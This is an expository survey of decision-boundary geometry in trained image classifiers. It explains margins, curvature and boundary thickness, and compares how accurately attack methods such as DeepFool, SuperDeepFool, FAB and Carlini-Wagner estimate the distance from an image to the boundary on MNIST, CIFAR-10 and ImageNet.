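# Distance, Curvature and Thickness of Decision Boundaries in Trained Neural Networks

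## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Since the early 2010s the program has usually been a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are set by training on labelled examples. Because every possible picture gets a label, the classifier divides the set of all pictures into regions, one per label. The surfaces where these regions meet are its decision boundary. Researchers began to measure this boundary closely after they found that a network can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a second picture that a person cannot tell from the first. The boundary must then pass very near the photograph, and its position and shape determine which small changes to the photograph alter its label.

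### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three, for red, green and blue, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels is therefore a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a single point x in a space of d = 3,072 dimensions, where lengths and right angles work as they do in two dimensions. A change to the picture is an arrow r from x to the new picture x + r.

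Three image datasets recur throughout the literature. MNIST consists of grey images of handwritten digits in ten classes, each 28 by 28 pixels (d = 784), with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing according to *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015). CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels, with 10,000 used for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet, in the version that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), has 1,281,167 training and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. Many ImageNet networks take in crops of 224 by 224 pixels (d = 150,528), the standard size according to *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020).

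The l2 norm of a perturbation r is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale produces a change with l-infinity norm 8/255, or about 0.031, and l2 norm 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74. The same brightening of an ImageNet crop has the same l-infinity norm, but its l2 norm is about 12.2. A perturbation of size 1 can therefore be invisible or obvious, depending on the norm and the dataset.

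### Logits, regions and the boundary

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit f_k(x) for class k, and the predicted label is the class with the highest logit. To turn logits into probabilities, networks apply the softmax function, which Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) set out in their review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / [exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_C(x))],

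where C is the number of classes. The results are positive, add up to 1 and keep the order of the logits.

Most of the geometry concerns two classes at a time. Let i be the class that the network assigns to x, and j a rival. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, work with the logit difference

F(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x).

F is positive where class i outscores class j and negative where j outscores i. The boundary between the two classes is the set where F = 0. Under softmax, p_i / p_j = exp(F), so the two classes are equally probable at F = 0, and class i is about 7.4 times as probable as class j at F = 2. Because F = 0 is one equation in d unknowns, the boundary has d − 1 dimensions. It is a curve when d = 2, a surface when d = 3, and a 3,071-dimensional hypersurface for CIFAR-10.

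With ten classes there are 45 pairs, each with its own set F = 0. At some points on such a set, a third class has a higher logit than both classes in the pair. These points lie inside the third class's region, so the predicted label does not change there. The decision boundary contains only the inputs at which the two highest logits are equal.

In CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, the inputs that receive the same label seem to form one connected region rather than many scattered pieces. Fawzi and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of inputs with the same predicted label and searched for a path between each pair that never left the region. They found one every time, even when they replaced one endpoint with a random point that they had nudged until the network gave it the right label. The search only checked sampled points along each path, so this is strong evidence but not proof. The regions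 are not convex, since a random blend of two same-label images stayed inside the region only about 80% of the time, and blends of five or more usually fell outside.

### Gradient, Hessian and the one exact distance

The gradient ∇F(x) is the list of d numbers that give the rate at which F changes as each pixel value increases. As an arrow, it points in the direction in which F rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. F is zero everywhere on the boundary, so its rate of change along the boundary is also zero. Directions with zero rate of change are at right angles to the gradient, so the gradient at a boundary point is perpendicular to the boundary. The minimal perturbation r*(x), the smallest change to x that changes the label, is also perpendicular to the boundary at the point x + r*(x), as Fawzi and colleagues note.

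The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives, which record how the gradient itself changes from place to place. Together the two give the standard approximation for a small step r,

F(x + r) ≈ F(x) + ∇F(x)·r + ½ r·H r,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. If H is zero throughout, the gradient is the same everywhere and the boundary is perfectly flat. A nonzero H allows it to bend, and r·H r is larger in some directions than in others. The table has d × d entries: about 9.4 million for CIFAR-10 and 22.7 billion for an ImageNet crop. That is a good part of the reason why so many curvature results come from small images.

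For a linear classifier the distance to the boundary has an exact formula. Here F(x) = w·x + b, with a fixed list of weights w and a constant b, so the gradient is w at every point. To reach the boundary, a change r must satisfy w·r = −F(x). Now w·r can never exceed the length of w times the length of r, and it reaches that limit only when the two arrows are parallel. Hence the shortest r runs along w, and

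distance = |F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖,

where ‖∇F(x)‖ is the l2 length of the gradient. The change itself is r*(x) = −F(x) w / ‖w‖², the form in which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) state it in *DeepFool*.

Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.8), and F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2. Then F = 1.8 + 3.2 − 2 = 3. The gradient is (3, 4), with length 5, so the boundary F = 0 is 3/5 = 0.6 away. The minimal perturbation is −(3/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.36, −0.48), which leads to the point (0.24, 0.32), where F = 0.72 + 1.28 − 2 = 0. If only the second pixel can change, it has to be lowered by 3/4 = 0.75. This distance, measured only along the allowed directions, is called the margin in a subspace, and it can never be smaller than the full margin. Under the l-infinity norm, F is divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4 = 7, so lowering both pixels by 3/7, about 0.43, is enough to reach the boundary.

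With more than two classes, one computes this distance for every competing class and keeps the smallest. The class with the nearest boundary need not be the one with the second-highest logit. If the example had a third class that trailed the winner by 4 logits instead of 3, and the gradient of that difference had length 10, the boundary with that class would be only 4/10 = 0.4 away. A logit gap alone is a poor measure of distance, because the same gap can correspond to different distances depending on how steeply F falls.

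In a real network the gradient changes along the way, so the formula gives only an estimate. DeepFool applies it repeatedly, recomputing the gradient after each step.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. It means an input that has been changed slightly and deliberately to make a network misclassify it. For an image x, Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign that label to x + r, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is intractable, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for the wrong label. They succeeded on every image they tried. For AlexNet, a 2012 ImageNet network, the root-mean-square change per pixel value over 64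 images was 0.0065, less than 2 steps out of 255. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units and a test error of 1.64%, reducing accuracy on the training images to zero took a larger average change of 0.058, an l2 length of about 1.6. Some of the altered digits also fooled other networks, at rates between 2% and 87% depending on the pair, which suggests that parts of the boundaries of separately trained networks lie in similar positions.

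Szegedy and colleagues thought of adversarial examples as rare "pockets" in the input space that random sampling would hardly ever hit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the main cause is the networks' linear nature. In the linear formula, an attacker who can change every pixel value by a small amount ε can shift F by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and with thousands of pixels that sum can be large even when each weight is tiny. Isolated pockets would appear as local intrusions in the boundary, whereas a nearly linear network should have a nearly flat boundary that is close to the input along a broad range of directions.

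Experimenters report vulnerability as average margin or robust accuracy. To find the average margin, they estimate the length of r*(x) for each image and take the mean. Robust accuracy at ε is the fraction of test images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε. These are the correctly classified images whose margin, measured in the same norm, is larger than ε. Average margin doesn't require choosing ε, but a few images with very large margins can inflate it. Robust accuracy depends on the choice of ε and is unaffected by how far a margin exceeds it.

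Adversarial training is the main attempt to move the boundary away from the data. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates it as two nested optimisations. For each training image, an adversary picks the perturbation within ε that makes the loss as large as possible, and training looks for the weights that minimise the average of these losses. The inner search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within ε of the image, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves back inside the limit whenever it leaves it. The weights are then updated using the perturbed image. On CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, a wide residual network trained this way classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached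 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. The 45.8% is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, since a better attack could only lower it.

Researchers still widely regard adversarial training as the state-of-the-art defence, according to *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. The network with ordinary training had 95.25% accuracy on clean images and 0% under perturbations of l2 length 0.5, while the adversarially trained network had 90.83% and 65.4%. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares several defences on three image tasks at several resolutions, and adversarial training produced the most robust model in every case but one.

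### Why distance is not enough

The margin of an image is the size of the smallest change that alters its classification. How many other changes of about that size also succeed depends on how the boundary curves. Suppose the image is a point on a plane and the nearest boundary point lies 0.6 to its right. If the boundary is a straight vertical line, a straight path at 60 degrees to the shortest route meets it after 1.2. If the boundary is a circle centred on the image, every straight path meets it after 0.6. If the rival class occupies only a disc of radius 0.6 that lies to the right of the nearest point and touches it, any straight path more than 30 degrees from the shortest route misses it. The margin is 0.6 in all three cases. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues rightly warn against treating curvature as a weakness in itself, since how easily a classifier can be fooled at a given image depends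 on distance, not shape. However, they report that in trained networks the curved directions tend to coincide with the vulnerable ones, an empirical finding that could not have been deduced from the margins.

Distance and curvature don't measure how abruptly the network's confidence changes at the boundary. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by ten leaves F = 0 at exactly the same inputs, so every margin and curvature stays the same, but the probabilities swing from one class to the other ten times as fast. In the two-pixel example, the gap between the two probabilities grows from 0 to 0.75 over a distance of 0.39 from the boundary before the multiplication and 0.039 after it. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, use "boundary thickness" for the width of this transition. They illustrate it with two toy classifiers that have the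 same margin but different thickness, and argue that the thicker one is harder to attack.

Adversarial training shows why the separate measurements matter. Mądry and colleagues expected robust networks to need a more complicated boundary. They illustrated this with a two-dimensional sketch of points that a straight line separates. They put a small square around each point to represent the allowed perturbations, and showed that only a winding line keeps all the squares on their proper sides. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundaries of CIFAR-10 networks near test images and found that they were flatter in the adversarially trained network. Both can be right, since a boundary may wind over long distances and still be flat close to each image, but only a measurement of curvature could reveal the local flatness.

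## Estimating the distance from an image to the decision boundary

For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the distance from an image to the decision boundary. Deep networks have no such formula, so every reported distance comes from a search, and the result depends a good deal on the search method. For one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool gives a median distance of 0.26, while a later refinement of it gives 0.09.

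### Why nobody computes the margin exactly

A solver can be certain it has found the margin only after showing that no shorter change in any direction crosses the decision boundary. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that finding the margin is a non-convex problem and, for any non-trivial classifier, NP-hard. No known algorithm therefore solves every case in a time that stays manageable as networks grow.

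Some solvers compute the distance exactly. Most image networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the whole network becomes linear, and finding the nearest boundary point is easy. But there can be too many on-off patterns to check one by one. Units that cannot switch anywhere near the image can be ignored, but n remaining units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, about a billion for n = 30. A single convolutional layer with 64 channels at full CIFAR-10 resolution has 65,536 units. Mixed-integer programming represents each remaining unit with a 0-or-1 variable and discards large groups of patterns at once. Even so, Croce and Hein call it computationally prohibitive for large, normally trained networks.

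How hard a network is to solve exactly depends on how many of its units are undecided. This number can differ greatly between networks of the same size, so exact solvers have no fixed size limit. Training methods that keep units from switching near the data make a network easier to solve. In 2026, Paiton and colleagues still described an exact solution as infeasible for deep networks.

Researchers therefore compute bounds on the margin. If x + r has a different label from x, the margin is at most the length of r, so any successful attack gives an upper bound. A certified lower bound comes from a proof that no change shorter than a given length alters the label. A failed attack does not give a lower bound, since a better one might succeed. Nearly all the distances in studies of boundary geometry are upper bounds, many of them computed with DeepFool.

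### DeepFool step by step

Let i be the label of the original image x, and let F_k = f_i − f_k be the logit difference with a rival class k. DeepFool starts at x₀ = x and does the following at each point x_t:

1. Compute F_k(x_t) and its gradient for every rival class k.
2. Pretend that each F_k is linear, so that its boundary lies F_k(x_t) / ‖∇F_k(x_t)‖ away, and pick the class l with the smallest such distance.
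3. Move to that linearized boundary: x_{t+1} = x_t − F_l(x_t) ∇F_l(x_t) / ‖∇F_l(x_t)‖².
4. If the network still outputs label i, go back to step 1 from the new point. Otherwise stop.

The estimate of r*(x) is the total displacement from x, multiplied by 1.02 because the steps often converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it. For the l-infinity norm, step 2 divides by the sum of the absolute gradient entries, as in the linear case, and step 3 changes every pixel value by that quotient, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry.

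For two classes, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out, this is Newton's method for finding a root of F, which need not be the root nearest to x. They say that their algorithm is greedy and may miss the optimal perturbation, though they believed that its perturbations were close to minimal.

In 2015, DeepFool's average perturbation on NIN, a CIFAR-10 network, was 2.3% of the image's l2 length. The optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues gave 2.4%, but took over 50 seconds per image on a laptop, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by the same amount in the direction of the sign of its loss gradient, gave 12%. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool gave 0.19% and FGSM 4.7%.

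Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also showed that a crude method of estimating robustness can lead to a wrong conclusion. They trained NIN further on FGSM examples and tracked its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM estimates exaggerated the effect of the extra training and missed a loss of robustness after the first pass through the data, which DeepFool detected. DeepFool is now a crude method too, and can mislead in the same way.

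### A worked example

Suppose a classifier with two inputs and two classes has F(x, y) = 4 − x² − 4y². Its decision boundary is the ellipse x² + 4y² = 4, and we start inside it at (1, 0.2).

At (1, 0.2), F = 4 − 1 − 0.16 = 2.84, and the gradient is (−2, −1.6), with length 2.56. DeepFool's first step has length 2.84/2.56 = 1.11 and leads to (1.87, 0.89). F is −2.67 there, so the label has changed and the algorithm stops. The 2% overshoot would make the distance 1.13.

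The step is far too long because F drops faster and faster along it. The gradient's length at the landing point is 8.06, more than three times the constant value that the linear formula assumed. Searching back along the same line for the point where the label changes gives (1.54, 0.64), at a distance of 0.70.

The true nearest point is (1.23, 0.79), at a distance of 0.63, so the estimate is still 10% too high after the search back. Searching further along that line cannot improve it, because DeepFool's step followed the gradient at the starting point, 39 degrees above the horizontal, and the shortest path to the boundary is at 69 degrees.

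The example also gives a lower bound on the margin. The second derivatives of F are −2 and −8, so the gradient's length can grow by at most 8 per unit of distance. Over a distance s, F can therefore fall by at most 2.56s + 4s². This reaches 2.84 at s = 0.58, so no change shorter than 0.58 can alter the label. Together, the search and the bound place the margin between 0.58 and 0.70, although neither finds the nearest point.

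A certificate for a real network needs a similar limit on how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. The slack in these limits accumulates from layer to layer, so the certified distance can be far below the distance that an attack finds.

### Methods that tighten the estimate

The Carlini-Wagner attack of 2017 turns the search into one smooth minimisation of the squared length of r plus a penalty. The penalty is c times the smallest logit difference at x + r, and it becomes zero once the label changes. If c is too small the label never changes, and if c is too large r is longer than necessary, so the attack repeats the whole optimisation for several values of c, which takes a lot of computation.

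DDN ("decoupling direction and norm") avoids the penalty. It keeps a current length for the perturbation, takes a step along the normalized gradient, and rescales the result to that length. If the current point is misclassified, DDN shortens the length a little, and otherwise it lengthens it. FMN extends the idea to other norms. Croce and Hein's FAB attack linearizes the boundary as DeepFool does, but it projects onto the part of the linearized boundary that respects the pixel limits and pulls each new point back toward the original image.

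Researchers can also measure distance with a fixed-size attack such as PGD by doubling or halving ε until the attack switches between failure and success, then narrowing the interval by bisection.

*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) aims to correct the direction of DeepFool's perturbations. On CIFAR-10 networks, it tested whether these perturbations end on the boundary and meet it at a right angle, as a minimal perturbation does. On a ResNet-18, most of them still changed the label when shrunk by several percent, so they had gone past the boundary. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the boundary's perpendicular, which should be 1, was 0.89 for the small LeNet but 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for the wide residual network WRN-28-10. The last two correspond to angles of about 80 degrees.

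Their remedy is one extra operation. After DeepFool has reached a point x̃ with a new label, SuperDeepFool takes the gradient w of the logit difference at x̃ and keeps only the part of the perturbation that runs along w:

x_new = x + [(x̃ − x)·w / ‖w‖²] w.

If x_new has the original label, the algorithm runs DeepFool from there and projects again. A search along the final line removes any overshoot. In the ellipse example, one projection changes the direction from 39 to 62 degrees, and the search along the new line stops at a distance of 0.635, compared with the true distance of 0.632.

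On the two larger networks the projection raised the cosines to 0.72 and 0.80. These are still angles of roughly 40 degrees, so the perturbations improved but did not meet the condition for a minimum. More projections did not help. On a CIFAR-10 network, three projections after each DeepFool step gave a median distance of 0.14, while a single projection after DeepFool had crossed the boundary gave 0.10. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suspect that repeated projections, each of which shortens the perturbation, undo DeepFool's progress toward the boundary.

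The table gives their median l2 distances, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets. The networks are an ordinary WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and two ResNet-50s on ImageNet, one with ordinary and one with adversarial training.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
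| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

A perturbation of l2 length 0.09, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by less than 0.5 on the 0–255 scale.

DeepFool's distance estimates are the least stable. In a separate comparison by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, DeepFool gave a median distance of 0.19 for a normally trained WRN-28-10, and searching back along the line toward the original image reduced it to 0.16. The same search shortened DeepFool's distances by 15 to 19% on three adversarially trained networks, but made little or no difference to those from DDN, FAB and FMN. Estimates made with DeepFool should therefore at least include this search.

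### How far each method stays from the best-known distance

An attack's inventors usually choose the settings for comparing it with older attacks. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, all with the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. SuperDeepFool was not among the attacks, so its lead in the table above comes from its inventors' own tests.

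Since the true margins are unknown, Cinà and colleagues took the smallest distance that any attack found for an image as its best-known distance. They then compared curves of robust accuracy against ε. Their score for an attack amounts to a ratio of two sums over the correctly classified test images. If ε₀ is the largest best-known distance among these images, the numerator sums ε₀ minus the distance that the attack found, with zero for any image where that distance is above ε₀. The denominator sums ε₀ minus the best-known distance. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best-known distance on every image.

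The score does not measure percentage error in distance. Suppose two images have best-known distances 0.1 and 0.3, and an attack finds 0.2 and 0.3. Then ε₀ is 0.3 and the score is 0.1/0.2 = 50%, even though the attack matches the best-known distance for the second image.

The l2 scores below are for the five CIFAR-10 networks. The first was trained normally, and the second comes from a certified defence. The third was trained with a confidence-calibrated version of adversarial training. The fourth uses k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The fifth was trained adversarially with extra data augmentation.

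| Attack | Ordinary | Certified | Adversarial, calibrated | k-winners | Adversarial, augmented | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| FMN | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |

Cinà and colleagues combined APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the search over ε, and it tied with DDN at 92.9%. Nearly all the best attacks normalize the gradient so that its length does not affect the step size, and the top-ranked ones also change their step size during the attack. No attack reached 100%, so even the best one missed the shortest known perturbation on some images.

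An attack's score also depends on its implementation. DeepFool scored 40.6% in one library and 32.3% in another. On ImageNet in the l2 norm, APGD scored 36.2% with its original code and 95.9% with a reimplementation. The original maximised the cross-entropy loss, while the reimplementation used a loss based on logit differences.

These scores are best read as a ranking. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, one broken implementation of APGD made a single forward pass, computed no gradients and succeeded only on the 5.2% of images that the network already misclassified. Under the score's definition it should get zero, but its listed score is 66.2%. The scores of attacks that often fail are therefore unreliable. The DDN and DeepFool implementations above succeeded on nearly every image, except for DeepFool on the certified network, where it succeeded on 93%.

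Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, build on this benchmark. They call the curve from the pooled best distances the "attack frontier" and look for small sets of attacks that come close to it with limited computation. A greedy procedure gives each attack more passes only while they shorten the distances enough to justify the extra computation, so some attacks get 100 or 200 passes instead of 1,000. They compared these sets with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks for estimating robust accuracy at one fixed ε, on 13 networks not used to build them. In the l2 norm, their 4,000-pass set did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes.

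Measuring distances is useful because the ranking of defences by robust accuracy can change with ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the l2 ranking. A minimum-norm attack gives robust accuracy at every ε in one run.

The frontier is itself an upper bound. A new attack can lower it, and neither benchmark measures how far the frontier is from the true margins.

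### Gradients that vanish or mislead

All these attacks use the gradient at one point to predict what the network does some distance away. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, found that this can fail. They used FGSM to detect whether points lie near the boundary, as part of estimating its volume. When they trained networks for many epochs past the best test loss, points away from the boundary increasingly had loss gradients close to zero, often computed as exactly zero. FGSM then became much less effective, except near the training data. They attribute this to the network function having converged far from the boundary, and they advise using a different attack there.

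High confidence alone can shrink the loss gradient. With two classes and a softmax output, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −∇F / (1 + exp(F)), which at F = 10 is about 22,000 times shorter than the gradient of F. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so short gradients do not affect it until some entries become exactly zero. FGSM then leaves the corresponding pixels unchanged.

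DeepFool avoids this problem if it uses logits. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the method in terms of class probabilities, and following that description literally changes the measured distance. With two classes, applying the linear formula to p_i − p_j gives a first step of length sinh(F)/‖∇F‖ instead of F/‖∇F‖. For the two-pixel linear classifier of the previous section, with F = 3 and a gradient of length 5, the step is 2.0, although the true distance is 0.6. DeepFool stops after this step because it has crossed the boundary.

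DeepFool fails on the k-winners-take-all network for a different reason. The network's output can jump when a small change to the input alters which activations are the k largest, so the slope at one point is a poor guide to the function a short distance away. DeepFool still changed the label of every image, but its score of 0.9% means that almost all its distances were at least as large as the largest best-known distance in the test set. A success rate of 100% is therefore no evidence that the distances are accurate. FAB, which also relies on the linearized boundary, failed on this network too, while DDN and FMN scored above 80%.

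DeepFool can also overestimate the distance on networks with certified training. On one such MNIST network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a median distance of 5.31 with DeepFool, 1.37 with SuperDeepFool and 1.26 with ALMA, an attack based on Lagrange multipliers. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on fewer than 5% of the images.

These errors vary between networks, so they can distort comparisons. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Max-pooling raised the median distance from 0.40 to 0.90 when measured with DeepFool, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 when measured with SuperDeepFool. Both estimates increased with pooling. DeepFool's more than doubled, but the true gain was probably closer to a third.

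### Local minima and pixel limits

A search can also end at the wrong point even when the gradients are good. The ellipse has a second candidate for the nearest point, (1.48, −0.67), on its lower half and 1.00 away from the start. The perturbation to it is exactly perpendicular to the boundary, and every neighbouring boundary point is farther away, so a method that shortens its perturbation by small adjustments can get stuck there. A minimal perturbation must be perpendicular to the boundary, but this condition holds at local minima as well as the global one. Restarting from several points and pooling different attacks both help, but neither guarantees finding the global minimum.

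Distance estimates can also differ because some methods require x + r to be a valid image, with all values between 0 and 1, and others do not. The original DeepFool of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues does not. Consider again the two-pixel classifier F = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, now with the image (0.1, 0.8), where F = 1.5. The boundary is 0.3 away, but the nearest point on it is (−0.08, 0.56), which is not a valid image. Clipping the negative value to zero gives (0, 0.56), where F is 0.24 and the label has not changed. The nearest valid point on the boundary is (0, 0.5), at a distance of 0.316.

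The margin with pixel limits is at least as large as the margin without them, and the difference depends on how many pixels are near black or white. Methods enforce these limits differently. The DeepFool in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), an open-source library, clips the image to the limits after every step and again after the overshoot. FAB builds the limits into its projection. Paiton and colleagues passed them to a general-purpose optimiser as explicit constraints. When they later looked for the boundary along random directions between the perturbations they had found, they kept only the crossings inside the limits. That left as few as 40% of the directions for the network with ordinary training and 60% for the adversarially trained one.

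An attacker has to respect the limits. Someone studying only where the surface F = 0 lies can reasonably drop them, but margins computed with the limits should not be compared with margins computed without them.

### Measuring the margin in a subspace

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, estimated the distance to the boundary in chosen directions by restricting DeepFool to a subspace, which contains those directions and all their combinations. They used this method to compare margins across the frequency bands of images.

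The change to the algorithm follows from the linear case. Let P be the projection onto the subspace, which removes every component of an arrow outside it. For a step r inside the subspace, ∇F·r equals P∇F·r, so the shortest r that cancels F runs along P∇F and has length F/‖P∇F‖. The subspace version therefore replaces each gradient with its projection, both when it picks the nearest class and when it takes the step:

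x_{t+1} = x_t − F_l(x_t) P∇F_l(x_t) / ‖P∇F_l(x_t)‖².

In the two-pixel example, allowing only the second pixel to change turns the gradient (3, 4) into (0, 4), which gives the same 0.75 as before. For the ellipse with only horizontal moves, the projected gradient is (−2, 0) and the first step is 2.84/2 = 1.42, but the boundary is only 0.96 away in that direction. Searching back along the line finds the exact distance, because the one-dimensional subspace contains no other line to search.

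Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues chose DeepFool over attacks with a fixed ε because those do not return a distance. They chose it over Carlini-Wagner because that attack is slower, harder to tune and, they wrote, generally finds very similar perturbations. They left out the pixel limits because they wanted the distance to the boundary and did not need valid images. Later benchmarks contradict their claim that the two attacks find similar perturbations. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, the median distance was 0.31 with DeepFool, 0.21 with Carlini-Wagner, and 0.10 with both FAB and FMN.

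Subspace DeepFool therefore probably overestimates the margins, perhaps by different factors in different subspaces. When the projected gradient is tiny, the first step is very long, and the linear approximation can become less accurate over that distance. This error alone is unlikely to explain a large gap between two subspaces, such as a factor of ten, but small differences need to be checked with a stronger attack confined to the same subspace.

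## How margins are distributed and what they predict

A curve of robust accuracy against ε shows how margins are distributed. Its height at ε is the share of images whose margin exceeds ε, counting misclassified images as having a margin of zero. The curve falls steeply where many images have margins close to ε, and it crosses 50% at the median margin.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, checked this equivalence on adversarially trained networks. They used FAB to estimate the l-infinity margins of all 10,000 test images and counted the correctly classified images with margins above 8/255. This share differed from the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack at 8/255 by 1.3 percentage points on average for CIFAR-10 networks, and by 0.48 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

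For an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, Paiton and colleagues list an accuracy of 95.25% on clean images, 51.4% under l2 perturbations of size 0.1, 1.9% at 0.25 and 0% at 0.5. The median margin is therefore just above 0.1, close to the 0.09 that SuperDeepFool reported for a wide residual network. The figures come from only 100 correctly classified test images, and they match the share of those images that kept their label multiplied by the clean accuracy. If they were calculated that way, 46 of the 100 images have a margin of at most 0.1, 52 have one between 0.1 and 0.25, and two have one between 0.25 and 0.5. The sampling error is about 5 percentage points, so the true median could be slightly below 0.1.

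The area under the curve equals the average margin, because an image with margin m raises the curve only from ε = 0 to ε = m and so adds to the area in proportion to m. Joining the four points for the ResNet-50 with straight lines gives an average of about 0.12 for the 100 images. Since the curve never rises, the four points put the average between 0.06 and 0.19 even without assuming straight lines.

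Margins on MNIST are roughly ten times as large as on CIFAR-10. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, attacked normally trained networks with 1,000 steps of l2 PGD. On MNIST, a network with one hidden layer had 49.2% accuracy at perturbation size 1.0, so its median margin was about 1.0, and the small convolutional network LeNet had a median of about 1.4. On CIFAR-10, a five-layer convolutional network had 56.5% accuracy at size 0.1 and 37.4% at 0.2, so its median was between those sizes.

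### How margins change during ordinary training

*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* found that the decision boundary moves closer to the training images during training. Its experiments used convolutional and fully connected networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing). After every epoch (one pass through the training data), DeepFool estimated the average l2 and l-infinity margins on random samples of training and test images.

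Before training, the images lay very close to the boundary. The average margin jumped after the first epoch, then fell for the rest of training. Most of the drop came early, but it continued after the error rates were already low. The margins of training and test images did not differ significantly at any stage. Misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and their margins also shrank during training.

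Neither overfitting nor a lack of capacity explains the drop in margins. The margins fell while the test error was still falling, whereas overfitting would have raised it. The same architectures kept much larger margins under adversarial training, so they had enough capacity for them.

Using DeepFool is a weakness because it overestimates distances, but this probably doesn't explain the decline. If the experiments applied it to class probabilities, as the paper describes, the overestimate would grow as the network became more confident, which usually happens during training. The error should therefore make margins appear to grow.

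Wu and Yu found the same decline in logistic regression, a linear classifier whose margins can be computed exactly rather than estimated. They trained it to tell the 0s from the 1s in MNIST. The average margin dropped sharply within a few epochs and kept falling, on both training and test images. But the minimum margin, that of the image closest to the boundary, kept rising, even after the training error had reached zero.

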